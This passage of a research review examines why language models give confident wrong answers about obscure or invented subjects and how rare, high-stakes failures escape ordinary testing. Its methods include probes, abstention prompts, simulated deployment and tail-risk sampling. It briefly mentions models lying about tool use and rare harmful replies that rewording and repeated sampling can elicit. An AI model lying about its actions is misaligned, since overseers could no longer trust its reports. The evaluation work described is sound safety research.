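The last figure assumes that the probe works as well on the full set as it did on clear-cut cases, which the researchers did not test. Models that reason before answering take far longer to run. Generating eight answers to every question took an estimated 250–350 hours for each of the two largest models, and the researchers did not train probes for either one.

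This kind of sampling needs an answer key to mark the model's answers, so it can measure a model's knowledge in advance but cannot check a live question whose answer nobody knows. A probe needs the key only for its training examples, but it also needs access to the model's activations, which outside users of commercial models usually lack.

### Models that recognise the gap but answer anyway

A model can have a clear internal signal that a name is unfamiliar and still answer. In 2,520 responses about athletes, two-thirds of them about obscure or invented people, the four Bielik models declined twice and hedged once. Both refusals came from the largest model.

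The prompt asked for a one-sentence answer, which may have discouraged refusals, but Brzezinka found that the 12-billion-parameter Gemma model could still decline under the same instruction. It declined all five times for 28 of the 42 obscure athletes, 24 of the 42 invented ones and 7 of the 42 famous ones. The smaller Gemma model did not decline all five times for any athlete. The Bielik models had a stronger familiarity signal than the larger Gemma, so the difference in their behavior probably comes from post-training.

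All five models in the Arabic Wikipedia test hedged more when the question was in Arabic than when it was in English. Llama 3.1 hedged in at least one of its eight answers for 51.5% of unknown facts when asked in Arabic and 5.0% when asked in English.

A model could also respond to an unfamiliar name with a vaguer answer. Srinivas, Khatwani and Pacheco (2026) tested this idea in *Toward a Gricean Retreat*, taking it from the philosopher Paul Grice's account of cooperative conversation. For example, a speaker who does not know that the cyclist Allan Peiper was born in the Australian state of Victoria might still say he was born in Australia.

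Researchers tested Pythia, a family of base models with public training data, on real names and invented replacements. In a sample from each kind of fact, the median real name appeared 112 to 1,989 times in the training data, depending on the kind of fact, while the median invented name appeared at most twice. Probes separated the two groups with an AUROC above 0.90 in models with more than 2 billion parameters. Other probes could predict whether the model was about to give a specific or a general answer.

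The models nevertheless gave specific answers about both real and invented people. The smaller models assigned higher probability to correct general answers than to wrong specific ones, but the larger models did the reverse, even for invented names.

This result is less surprising for base models, which have learned only to continue text, than it would be for an assistant. A language model wrote the invented names, so the probes may have partly detected its style. The Polish comparison avoids this problem because it uses only real names, some famous and some obscure.

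### Why confident errors may show no warning

Huang and colleagues reached a conclusion that seems to contradict these results. They found "no early warning signal" inside a model when it was about to give a confident wrong answer. The studies compared different groups, however:

| Source | Groups compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Brzezinka | Famous and obscure real names | AUROC 0.97–1.00 |
| Aijaz and colleagues | Facts usually answered correctly and facts never answered correctly | AUROC 0.89–0.95 |
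| Ferrando and colleagues | Right and wrong answers | AUROC 0.73 |
| Huang and colleagues | Right and wrong answers, all with at least 95% confidence | No visible difference |

Huang and colleagues used the logit lens to see which word scored highest at each layer at the point where Mistral-7B gave its answer. No word was clearly ahead through roughly the first 85% of the layers. The eventual answer then scored far above the others in the last few layers, and the pattern was the same for right and wrong answers.

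Choosing only answers with at least 95% confidence makes the two groups alike from the start, because it excludes cases where an unfamiliar name lowered the model's confidence below that level. The logit lens can also miss a familiarity signal, because a direction that marks a name as unfamiliar does not have to favour any particular next word.

The groups being compared probably matter more than the tool. Brzezinka also used the logit lens, just before the answer, and measured how widely each layer spread its probability across possible words. This separated famous athletes from invented ones with an AUROC of 0.72 in the smallest model and about 0.98 in the two largest, whereas a similar measurement found no difference between groups that had the same confidence.

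One explanation for all these results is that many confident errors concern names the model recognises, as in the misfires that Anthropic described. Huang and colleagues trained probes on the activations behind confident errors, but to detect traces of the right answer rather than unfamiliar names. Running a familiarity probe on the same errors would test the explanation. A familiarity check before answering could catch many confident errors if most of the names proved unfamiliar, but would miss most of them if the names proved mostly familiar.

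## Can models be made to say that they do not know?

Developers can easily get a model to say "I don't know" more often, sometimes just by changing the prompt. It is much harder to make the model selective, so that it abstains on the questions it would get wrong and still answers those it would get right. In the most detailed test of prompting covered here, GPT-5 mini withheld 64% of its wrong answers, but also 19% of its right ones.

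### Questions about things that do not exist

Invented concepts make a simple test, because any description of one is false. *PhantomBench* contains 62,411 of them, including 36,901 technical terms, mostly medical, scientific or legal. *PhantomBench* creates these terms by replacing half the words of a real term, often with a blend of two other words. For example, "nuclear chemistry" became "entermolecule chemistry", from "enteric" and "macromolecule". The other 25,510 concepts are names of events, works and places, which join a common pattern such as "Battle for" to a rarer word or phrase such as "Wagner".

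To filter out combinations that were real, the researchers searched a collection of 2.6 trillion tokens and discarded every candidate that appeared even once, 28% of the original 109,573. A later web search flagged 4.6% of a sample as real, but excluding those barely changed the results.

The researchers asked models whether each concept existed, what it meant, and when and where it originated or took place. Another model judged whether each reply abstained. The hallucination rate here is the share of replies that did not. These are the rates for 1,060 of the invented terms:

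| Model | Does it exist? | What does it mean? | When? | Where? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14% | 26% | 1% | 4% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 5% | 9% | 4% | 3% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 33% | 87% | 69% | 85% |
| gpt-oss-20B, low effort | 4% | 55% | 55% | 73% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 6% | 42% | 14% | 27% |

When asked directly whether the terms were real, gpt-oss-20B accepted only 4% of them, yet it gave a place of origin for 73%. The researchers' explanation is that a question such as "Where was X discovered?" presumes that X exists, and models tend to accept that premise. The researchers did not test why models do this. One likely reason is that such questions in the training text are usually about real things.

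The pattern does not hold for every model. Llama 3.1 8B did worse on the direct question than on questions about dates and places. The scoring may explain some of this, because it counted a reply with no date as an abstention even if the reply treated the concept as real.

An abstention can also contain errors. The researchers read 64 replies in which a model abstained and found false information about related subjects in 11 of them. For instance, when asked about an invented "Delta Air train crash", Mistral 7B said the crash was not widely known and then described another accident that never happened.

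### Invented concepts as a substitute for rare ones

Tests on obscure subjects are hard to build because someone has to find the right answers. Invented concepts avoid this problem, but they are useful for studying obscurity only if models respond to them as they do to rare real ones.

To check this, the researchers asked eight models the same questions about rare concepts, which appeared at most 15 times in the text collection, and common ones, which appeared at least 500 times. Across the 64 combinations of model, question type and kind of concept, the abstention rate for invented concepts correlated at 0.777 with the rate for rare concepts and at 0.306 with the rate for common ones.

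Models also abstained in similar ways on invented and rare concepts. The researchers sorted abstentions into five types, such as admitting uncertainty, asking for context or suggesting a typing error. For the median model, 9% of abstentions on invented concepts would have to change type to match the mix on rare concepts, compared with 43% to match the mix on common ones.

So how often a model abstains on invented concepts is a reasonable guide to how readily it abstains on rare ones. It does not measure how often the model errs on rare concepts, because a description of a rare but real disease may be correct. The two abstention rates can also differ even when they are highly correlated.

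### Size, reasoning and specialist training

Larger models did not reliably abstain more. Qwen 3 models were asked where an invented event or other named thing was located. Their hallucination rate fell from 33% at 1.7 billion parameters to 16% at 14 billion, but was 43% at 32 billion. Llama 3.3 70B gave meanings for 51% of the invented terms, while the older Llama 3.1 8B did so for 26%.

The reasoning models rarely accepted an invented concept as real when asked directly, but they often described one when the question presumed that it existed. More reasoning seemed to help, as gpt-oss-20B gave dates for 55% of invented terms at low effort and 31% at medium effort. However, the 31% covers only the 51% of replies that the model finished before reaching its length limit. The comparison is misleading if the model was more likely to reach that limit on some kinds of question than on others.

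Specialist training had mixed effects. These are average rates on invented terms from each model's own field:

| Field | General model | Specialist version |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Gemma 3 4B: 90% | MedGemma 4B: 47% |
| Medicine | Mistral 7B: 67% | BioMistral 7B: 76% |
| Law | Mistral 7B: 64% | SaulLM 7B: 90% |

Specialist training may teach a model to write fluent medical or legal text without teaching it which terms are real, so a hospital or law firm cannot assume that a specialist model is safer on unfamiliar terms.

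### Why a refusal rate is not enough

A program that replied "I don't know" to everything would have a hallucination rate of zero on invented concepts. *PhantomBench* checks for this by comparing each model's abstention rate on invented concepts with its rate on common ones. A selective model abstains often on invented concepts and rarely on common ones.

Most of the eight models passed this check. The three with the lowest hallucination rates (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Qwen 3 8B) also abstained relatively often on common concepts, so general caution may explain part of their low rates. The researchers did not run this check on Qwen 3 32B or Llama 3.3 70B, so it is unclear whether those larger models are less selective or just less cautious.

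The check also has a weakness, because some questions do not fit the concept. A model that declines to say where an everyday medical term "was discovered" is not being too cautious. Models often abstained on common concepts because they treated the concept as real but the question as inapplicable.

### Stating rewards in the prompt

A prompt can tell a model how many points each outcome is worth, which might counter the habit of guessing that ordinary scoring encourages. Zong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *I-CALM*, tried this with three prompts, each of which also asked for the model's confidence:

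- **Penalty:** 1 point for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one.
- **Penalty and reward:** the same, plus 0.4 points for "I don't know".
- **Full prompt:** the same points, plus five principles about truthfulness, humility, evidence, responsibility and clarity.

The points were only mentioned in the prompt and did not affect the model's weights. Whenever a model abstained, the researchers also asked for its best guess, to see whether abstaining had prevented a wrong answer or withheld a correct one.

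They compared these prompts with an ordinary question, an instruction to say "I don't know" when unsure, and a cut-off that kept only the answers with the highest stated confidence. GPT-5 mini's results on the 14,267 questions in PopQA were:

| Method | Questions answered | Share of answers that were wrong | Errors withheld | Right answers kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary question | 97% | 53% | 5% | 99% |
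| "I don't know" if unsure | 29% | 22% | 88% | 47% |
| Penalty | 85% | 49% | 25% | 96% |
| Penalty and reward | 69% | 42% | 48% | 90% |
| Full prompt | 56% | 36% | 64% | 81% |
| Confidence cut-off | 56% | 32% | 66% | 82% |

The simple instruction prevented the most wrong answers but also more than half of the right ones. With it, Llama 3 8B answered only 0.2% of questions. Asking models for their confidence helped prevent such excessive caution. When the researchers removed that request from the full prompt, GPT-5 mini answered only 25% of questions.

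Zong and colleagues score selectivity by adding the share of errors withheld to the share of right answers kept, then subtracting 100%. A model that always answers or always abstains scores zero. They report that the full prompt beat the confidence cut-off by 28.7% on this score. That figure is the average of a loss of 8% for GPT-5 mini, a gain of 16% for a small Gemini model and a gain of 78% for Llama 3 8B, so most of the advantage comes from the weakest model.

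**Models did not follow the stated scoring rule closely.** When abstaining earns 0.4 points, answering raises the expected score only if the chance of being right is above 70%. Under the full prompt, 36% of GPT-5 mini's answers were wrong. It scored 4,823 points in total, compared with the 5,707 it would have scored by abstaining on every question.

Increasing the penalty for a wrong answer from 1 point to 100 should have raised the threshold for answering to 99.4%. But without the five principles, GPT-5 mini withheld 48% of its errors at the lower penalty and 47% at the higher one. A prompt that merely states a large penalty may therefore do little to make a model more careful with a high-stakes query.

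Raising the reward for abstaining had more effect. With a reward of 40 points, the model withheld 78% of its errors, though it still gave 68% of its right answers when it should have given none. It seems to have treated the reward as a hint to abstain more often, without calculating when an answer was worthwhile.

The full prompt also did little on SimpleQA Verified, a set of 1,000 harder questions. GPT-5 mini answered all of them when asked normally and 74% of them with the full prompt. In both cases, 87% of its answers were wrong.

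### Common and rare facts

To see whether the prompts respond to obscurity, Zong and colleagues compared the third of PopQA questions with the most popular answers and the third with the least popular. They used the page views of the answer, so a question about an obscure film by a famous director would count as common. The following shares of all questions for GPT-5 mini are calculated from the paper's results and may be off by about a percentage point:

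| Facts | Prompt | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common | Penalty | 57% | 30% | 13% |
| Common | Full prompt | 49% | 15% | 36% |
| Rare | Penalty | 29% | 54% | 17% |
| Rare | Full prompt | 22% | 25% | 52% |

The full prompt increased abstention by 35 percentage points on rare facts and 23 on common ones. On rare facts, the model avoided about four errors for each right answer it lost, compared with two on common facts.

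GPT-5 mini made this better trade on rare facts because it had more errors to avoid there, not because it was better at spotting them. It withheld about 64% of its errors on rare facts and 63% on common ones, and it kept 78% and 82% of its right answers. The older GPT-4o mini does seem to have responded to rarity itself, since it withheld 72% of its errors and kept 85% of its right answers on rare facts, compared with 58% and 81% on common ones.

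Even with the full prompt, 53% of the answers GPT-5 mini gave about rare facts were wrong, compared with about 23% for common facts. It earned 845 points on the rare questions but would have earned about 1,900 by abstaining on all of them. On the common questions, it earned more by answering selectively than it would have by always abstaining. In practice, nobody can apply the exact rule of abstaining on every rare question, because it requires knowing how popular the right answer is.

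Stated confidence was also less reliable on rare facts. With the full prompt, GPT-5 mini's expected calibration error was 0.18 on rare facts and 0.07 on common ones. For GPT-4o mini, the figures were 0.42 and 0.23.

This matters for a further method that Zong and colleagues propose, which chooses a confidence cut-off to keep the share of wrong answers below a target:

1. Collect the model's answers to a set of test questions, with its stated confidence in each.
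2. For each possible cut-off, calculate a cautious upper limit on the share of accepted answers that are wrong.
3. Choose the lowest cut-off whose upper limit is within the target.

With 95% probability, the chosen cut-off will meet the target on new questions, provided they come from the same mix as the test questions. But the guarantee covers only the average error rate across all questions. If most queries concern famous subjects, the system could meet a 5% target while getting far more than 5% of its answers about obscure subjects wrong. A developer who wants a guarantee for obscure subjects needs to test the system on those subjects separately and set a cut-off for them.

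### Training and the differences between leading models

Models can be trained to abstain routinely when they do not know an answer. Zong and colleagues describe methods that teach a model a specific way to abstain, or that change the reward so that abstaining scores higher than a wrong answer. Other methods train the model to state its confidence more accurately.

Leading models differ greatly in how often they guess. The testing firm Artificial Analysis runs *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, its current version of the benchmark by Jackson and colleagues. The benchmark's hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions that a model did not answer correctly. Google's Gemini 4 Argon had a rate of 4% at high effort.

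Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest accuracy on the test, 79%, and a net score of 67 (the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones). It therefore answered about 12% of all questions wrongly, or about 57% of the 21% it did not get right. That 57% is its hallucination rate, which is far higher than Argon's.

Argon was less accurate than Fable but gave fewer wrong answers. Versions of Fable 5.2 have the three best net scores, from 64 to 67, so Argon scored at most 64. Given its hallucination rate of 4%, its accuracy was at most about 66%, and its wrong answers were at most about 4% of all questions.

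Which model is better depends on how harmful a wrong answer is. The net score subtracts one point for each wrong answer. If it subtracted nine, Fable would fall from 67 to −29, while a model with 50% accuracy and a hallucination rate of 4% would score 32.

A model that knows very little can also have the lowest hallucination rate. In a September 2026 snapshot of an earlier version of the test, Artificial Analysis listed MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, with the lowest rate, 1%. Low hallucination alone does not earn a high net score, because a model that abstains on everything gets zero.

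Comparing successive models gives better evidence that developers can reduce guessing without losing many right answers. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that the hallucination rate fell from 92% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort, while accuracy rose modestly. The newer model may also have learned more facts, which could hide some right answers lost by declining to answer more often. The Next Web (2026) reported that Astra's hallucination rate was 4.2% in OpenAI's own testing, so rates from the two tests are not comparable.

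Google's newer model also guesses less than its predecessor. The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* reports that the model's hallucination rate was 38 percentage points lower than Gemini 3 Pro's. That drop alone does not show how many questions the newer model declined that it could have answered correctly.

Developers now have some incentive to make these changes. According to Raschka, the firm's overall ranking of models weights accuracy on this test at 10% and avoiding hallucination at 5%.

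The published scores show that newer models guess less often when they do not know the answer. The scores are broken down by subject area but not by how obscure the subject is, so they do not show whether the improvement is as large for a little-known disease as for a common one.

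## Why does ordinary testing miss rare, costly failures?

When a developer checks a random sample of answers, most of them are answers to common queries. The sample may include too few queries of a rare kind to show that the model often fails on them. Larger samples help, but for the rarest queries the developer would have to check an impractical number of answers.

### The arithmetic of a random review

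A hypothetical service answers a million queries a month, of which 1%, or 10,000, are both obscure and high-stakes. Reviewers check 1,000 answers at random, so on average they see 10 answers to these rare queries.

Suppose all 10 are right. If the model's true error rate on such queries is p, the chance of 10 right answers in a row is (1 − p)^10. The usual 95% upper bound is the error rate at which such a good result would happen only 5% of the time:

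(1 − p)^10 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/10) = 0.26

A model with a 10% error rate would answer all 10 test questions correctly 35% of the time. Even after a perfect score on those 10 questions, the true error rate could still be 26%, which would mean 2,600 wrong answers a month at 10,000 queries a month.

The overall error rate would not reveal the problem either. If the model errs on 2% of routine queries and 26% of the rare ones, which make up 1% of the total, its overall error rate is 2.24%. In a sample of 1,000 queries, chance typically moves the measured rate by about 0.4 percentage points, which is more than the 0.24 points that the rare queries add.

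To show with 95% confidence that the error rate on rare queries is below 1%, reviewers need n right answers in a row, where 0.99^n is at most 0.05:

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 = 298.1, so n = 299

Only one query in 100 is of this kind, so finding 299 of them takes about 29,900 random reviews.

| Rare cases checked, all right | Upper bound on the error rate | Random reviews needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 1,000 |
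| 30 | 9.5% | 3,000 |
| 100 | 3% | 10,000 |
| 299 | 1% | 29,900 |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | 299,500 |

Showing that the error rate is below 1% takes 299 cases if every answer is right, but 473 if one is wrong, which means about 47,300 random reviews. Even a model with a true error rate of 0.5% has a 78% chance of making at least one mistake in 299 cases. An error rate of 1% still means 100 wrong answers a month to high-stakes queries.

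These figures hold only if reviewers grade every answer accurately, which is hard when the subject is obscure. Reviewers would need only 299 reviews if they could pick out the rare queries in advance, so it matters a great deal how they divide their effort between rare and common queries.

### How small the high-stakes share can be

The 1% in this example is assumed, and some real shares are much smaller. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates how much of ChatGPT's traffic shows signs of a mental health crisis or of unhealthy attachment to the chatbot. The last two columns apply the arithmetic above to its figures.

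| Possible signs of | Users in a given week | Messages | Expected in 1,000 random messages | Random messages needed to find 299 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suicidal thoughts or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 0.5 | 598,000 |
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 0.1 | 2,990,000 |
| Heightened emotional attachment | 0.15% | 0.03% | 0.3 | 997,000 |

(For suicide, the share of users counts only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the share of messages also counts implicit signs.)

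A random sample of 1,000 messages would contain no sign of suicidal thinking 61% of the time. These conversations are high-stakes and rare in traffic, but they are not obscure in the sense used here, because a lot of text covers suicide and its prevention. The figures therefore do not measure the share of queries that are both obscure and high-stakes.

Software can search all the traffic for such messages, but it makes mistakes too. Suppose a classifier finds 95% of the messages that show signs of suicidal thinking and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. In a million messages, it would find 475 of the 500 real cases and raise 9,995 false alarms, so fewer than one flagged message in 20 would be a real case. OpenAI describes the same trade-off and accepts some false alarms to miss fewer cases. It also notes that signs of risk can be spread across messages or buried in ordinary conversations, so a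 reviewer who sees one message at a time may miss them.

Because these conversations are so rare, OpenAI supplements data from traffic by testing models before release on conversations chosen because they are likely to produce a bad response. The new GPT-5 model gave good responses in 91% of more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, up from 77% for the previous GPT-5 model.

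OpenAI warns that a 9% failure rate on this test does not mean the model fails in 9% of real conversations about suicide. The size of an improvement can also differ between tests and real traffic. In tests using difficult conversations about psychosis, mania and similar problems, bad responses fell from 73% to 8%, a drop of 89%. OpenAI estimates that they fell by 65% in real traffic.

Grading is also uncertain. Clinicians who graded the same responses agreed only 71–77% of the time, so whether a model makes no errors on 299 such cases could depend on who grades them.

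### Replaying real conversations

A developer can check far more answers if software marks them. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes one such method, which takes recent real conversations with an older model, removes the older model's last reply and has the new model write a replacement. Another model then checks the replacements for unwanted behaviour, such as lying about using a tool.

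OpenAI analysed about 1.3 million conversations and forecast the rates of 20 kinds of unwanted behaviour. The forecasts were typically off by a factor of 1.5, but in the largest miss for GPT-5.4, the forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and the actual rate was 35.2. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues) attributes most of the largest errors to differences between the simulation and the real service, which better engineering could reduce.

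The method cannot measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than about one in 200,000 messages. In a service that handles a billion messages daily, a failure at that rate would happen 5,000 times a day. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of a million conversations.

The sample also left out business accounts, traffic from other companies' software and conversations with attached files. This probably removed many queries from law firms and hospitals, where an error could do serious harm. The 20 behaviours did not include ordinary factual errors, which are harder for a checking model to detect because it needs the right answer for comparison.

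### Forecasting failures that have not happened yet

A test can contain useful information about failures even if every answer in it is acceptable. A model's replies to the same query vary, so a query that gets a safe reply once may get a harmful one on the thousandth attempt. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) call the chance that a given query produces a given behaviour its elicitation probability. They measure this probability for each query in a small test, then use the results to forecast the highest probability among the many more queries that a model receives after release.

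The forecast concerns the level that only one query in n exceeds. As n grows, this level rises, and the researchers convert each probability p into a score that should rise in a straight line:

score = −ln(−ln p)

score of the one-in-n query = α + β ln n

The researchers fit α and β to the ten highest scores in the test and extend the line. They justify this with extreme value theory, a branch of statistics that studies the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, these values follow one of three patterns, and the researchers assume the one that produces a straight line here.

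For example, suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries the highest elicitation probability is 1% and the tenth highest is 0.1%. Going from the one-in-100 query to the one-in-1,000 query has reduced −ln p from 6.9 to 4.6, or by a factor of 1.5. If the line continues, each further tenfold increase reduces it by the same factor:

| Query | −ln p | Elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| One in 100 | 6.9 | 0.1% |
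| One in 1,000 | 4.6 | 1% |
| One in 10,000 | 3.1 | 4.6% |
| One in 100,000 | 2.0 | 13% |

The researchers tested this on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, with up to 100,000 model-written queries for each of 19 substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the results for 10,000 or more, then compared the forecasts with the actual results. Their method fitted a line to the ten highest scores, while the baseline fitted a bell curve to all the scores. The table shows the factor by which each method's forecasts were typically off.

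| Quantity forecast | Line through the ten highest | Bell curve through all scores |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability of any query | 47 | 235 |
| Share of queries above a chosen probability | 6–7 | 2,000–11,000 |
| Chance of at least one harmful reply | 19 | 333 |

The line was much better than the baseline but far from precise. Its forecasts of the highest probability were within a factor of ten 72% of the time, so the other 28% were off by more than that. It also underestimated that probability less often, in 34% of cases compared with 72% for the baseline. Underestimates matter more than overestimates because they make a model look safer than it is.

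Most of these tests measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence or keyword, which takes little compute. In a smaller test, the researchers sampled at least 100 replies to each query and looked for useful instructions anywhere in them. In three-quarters of cases, they correctly predicted whether the highest probability would exceed 50%.

The third row of the table matters most for a service with many users, because small risks add up. If 10,000 queries each have a 0.01% chance of a harmful reply, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.9999^10,000, or about 63%.

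The method assumes that test queries and later queries are random draws from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues did not test what happens when the distribution changes. They note that people who want to misuse a model adapt their queries to it, and that users find new uses as models improve.

### Importance sampling

Measuring a very small elicitation probability by repetition takes a lot of computing. If a reply occurs once in 10,000 attempts, 500 attempts will usually produce none. Importance sampling is a standard way around this problem. Researchers sample from a different source that produces the rare event more often, then give each result a weight that corrects for the difference:

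estimate = average of (1 if the reply is harmful, 0 if not) × (probability under the original model ÷ probability under the altered model)

Suppose an altered model gives harmful replies half the time, and each of those replies is 5,000 times as likely as under the original model. In 500 attempts, about 250 replies are harmful, and each gets a weight of 1/5,000. The estimated rate of harmful replies for the original model is 250 × (1/5,000) ÷ 500, or one in 10,000. In practice the weights differ from reply to reply, and the more they vary, the less precise the estimate is.

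In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) applied this method to five open models and 313 harmful requests. Their estimates generally agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary replies per request but needed 10 to 20 times fewer replies.

Simply repeating a request can reveal harmful behavior that a single reply doesn't show. When Llama 3.1 8B gave its most likely reply to each request, 1.6% of the requests produced a harmful reply. After 10,000 random replies per request, 74% had produced at least one. For Olmo 3 7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 18%.

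The researchers also estimated how often two models hallucinated on 20 leading questions. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as ordinary repetition at every sample size. Its advantage was smaller than in a similar test of flattery, because the models hallucinated more often than they flattered. The questions were likely to cause hallucinations, so the test does not show how well the method works on ordinary questions.

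Small changes in wording could greatly change the risk. The researchers had another model reword each harmful request 25 times without trying to get around the safeguards. In one case, the estimated chance of a harmful reply from Llama rose from about one in 8 million to 28%. This sensitivity may not extend to factual questions, since Calderon and colleagues found that rewording a question did not significantly affect recall unless it reversed the question's direction.

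Angell and colleagues tested their forecasts for new queries by estimating risks from a random 30% of the reworded requests and comparing those estimates with the other 70%. The forecasts were reliable, but nearly every request had versions in both groups, so the test shows that the forecasts work for new wordings but not whether they work for new topics.

The accuracy of importance sampling also depends on how well the altered model reproduces the original one's failures. If half of a model's harmful replies are in English and half are in French, but the altered model almost never gives harmful replies in French, the estimate will usually be about half the true figure. Xun, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *PosteriorBench*, tested several ways to produce realistic samples of rare behaviour, including the type of altered model Angell and colleagues used. They compared the results with a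 billion replies from a small model and found no method that both used little compute and closely matched the original. The methods that used little compute stopped improving, while the more faithful ones required finding many real examples of the behaviour first.

### Approaching a rare event in stages

Importance sampling of this kind requires access to a model's weights, which the developers of most leading models keep private. RARETRAP, a method from Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, needs only the model's replies. It breaks one very rare event into a series of less rare ones:

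1. Send the model 1,000 random prompts and score how severe the behaviour is in each reply.
2. Keep the 100 prompts with the most severe replies, and note the lowest score among them.
3. Make small random changes to these prompts, keeping only changes whose replies reach that score, until there are 1,000 prompts again.
4. Repeat until many of the replies reach the target severity.

Each round before the last multiplies the estimated probability by 0.1. In one test, the target was a reply of at least 20,000 tokens from Nvidia's Nemotron Nano 9B. The longest tenth of replies had at least 637 tokens in the first round and at least 1,267 in the second. In the third and last round, 93% of replies reached 20,000 tokens. The estimated probability was therefore 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.93, or 0.93%, and the test used 2,800 prompts.

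Ordinary sampling would also have worked at that rate, since 2,800 prompts would have produced about 26 such replies. The method is more useful for rarer events. Using 3,700 prompts, it estimated a 0.023% probability that Claude Sonnet 4.6 would write a reply of at least 6,000 tokens. Ordinary sampling would have produced about one such reply from the same number of prompts. The method's average estimates closely matched those from ordinary sampling in four comparisons, but the researchers did not check its accuracy for much smaller probabilities.

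The prompts were random strings of tokens chosen with the help of a smaller model, not questions from users. Using a different small model changed some estimates by up to two orders of magnitude. Eshra and colleagues therefore present the results as a comparison of models under fixed conditions, not as estimates of how often users would see the behaviour.

They measured only overlong and repetitive replies, which suit the method because length and repetition increase gradually. Many factual errors don't develop this way. For example, there may be no series of slightly less wrong answers that leads to a model naming the wrong drug. Xun and colleagues similarly argue that unwanted behaviour in general usually either happens or does not. The size of a dosing error can be measured, but this requires knowing the right dose.

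### Topics missing from the sample

These methods are best at finding rare replies to the queries in a test. Errors about obscure facts often arise on queries that are themselves rare, and a model that does not know a fact may get it wrong on every attempt. The difficulty is including such a query in the test, and repeating it or sampling from an altered model adds little.

Suppose one query in 5,000 concerns a disease the model has no information about, and the model answers 95% of these queries wrongly. A test of 1,000 queries has an 82% chance of containing none of them. If the highest error probabilities in the test range from 0.1% to 1%, as in the earlier example, the forecast error probability for the one-in-10,000 query is 4.6%, but the true figure is at least 95%.

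The main assumption of Jones and colleagues, that the test queries come from the same mix as the later ones, holds in this example, but their forecast would still fail. The forecast follows a straight line, which works only if risk rises smoothly from one query to the next. Here the risk jumps when a query is about a subject the model has not learned.

The Good-Turing method can estimate the share of queries that concern topics missing from a sample. If 300 of 1,000 randomly chosen queries each concern a topic that appears only once in the sample, about 30% of future queries will concern topics not in the sample, as long as the mix of queries stays the same. But the estimate does not identify those topics or measure how well the model handles them.

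People who write test questions by hand don't have to wait for rare queries to appear, but they can include only topics they have thought of. Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling conversations that are likely to go wrong and then correcting for the imbalance. They acknowledge that this would not be enough if a new model created risks that older conversations did not bring out.

Testing also misses an error when the grader doesn't recognise it. Angell and colleagues used a language model to judge which replies were hallucinations. Aijaz and colleagues found that models from different families fail on many of the same facts, so a judge model that doesn't look facts up may miss errors about obscure ones.

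### Equal error rates, different severity

An error rate counts every error equally, so it can hide serious failures even when the sample is large enough. In *ERRORQUAKE*, Wang (2026) asked 21 open models 10,000 questions and had other language models score each answer from 0 (correct) to 4 (largely invented). Any score above 0 counted as an error, even for trivial imprecision, which helps explain why most of the error rates were above 50%.

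Wang summarised each model's errors with a slope, b, borrowed from the study of earthquakes:

log₁₀(number of errors with severity m or more) = a − b × m

A lower b means the number of errors falls more slowly as severity rises, so a larger share of them are severe. In 31 pairs of models, the error rates were within 5 percentage points but the 95% confidence intervals for b did not overlap. Wang reports 85 such pairs when the scores come from human consensus.

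The paper's main example is weaker than it looks. DeepSeek V3.2 and Ministral 14B both had an error rate of about 59%, but their slopes were 0.66 and 1.12. That suggests that DeepSeek makes more severe errors, yet the actual counts show nothing of the kind:

| Errors per million queries | DeepSeek V3.2 | Ministral 14B |
|---|---|---|
| Severity 2 or more | 69,424 | 99,975 |
| Severity 2.5 or more | 11,028 | 18,291 |
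| Severity 3 or more | 4,261 | 4,260 |
| Severity 3.5 or more | 501 | 752 |

The slopes are hard to compare because they can describe different ranges of severity. In the results for all 10,000 questions, Wang fitted DeepSeek's slope to every error but Ministral's only to errors of 2.5 or more. In a separate check, Wang fitted Ministral's slope to every error and got 0.53, which is lower than DeepSeek's.

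Other pairs of models give better evidence. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-Next 80B had error rates of 61% and 59%, but Llama made 9,750 errors of severity 3 or more per million queries, while Qwen made 3,252. Wang found 58 pairs with similar error rates but statistically significant differences in their rates of these severe errors. Wang describes the differences as reaching an order of magnitude, but the largest difference at this severity in the published table is about 3.5-fold.

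The severity scores are only moderately reliable. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the average score from two judge models had a reliability of 0.55, compared with 0.85 for the average of three human experts on 519 answers. In a human check of 340 answers that the judges had scored 2, 34% should have scored 0 or 0.5. In a pilot with 100 answers, the judges caught every error that a human considered severe, but only 18% of the answers they scored 2.5 or higher were that severe. The counts per million are therefore probably several times too high.

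The ranking of the models by slope was more consistent. Human and judge scores produced similar rankings, with a correlation of 0.89 across 15 models, but the ranking depended on the nine-step scale. When Wang reduced the scale to seven steps, the correlation with the original ranking fell to 0.43, and with five steps it fell to 0.16.

Wang also tried to predict errors of severity 3 or more on hard questions from the errors on easy ones. The prediction was within a factor of 1.5 for only 4 of the 21 models and too low for the other 17. Hard questions produced more errors at every level of severity, which Wang could not have detected from the easy questions alone.

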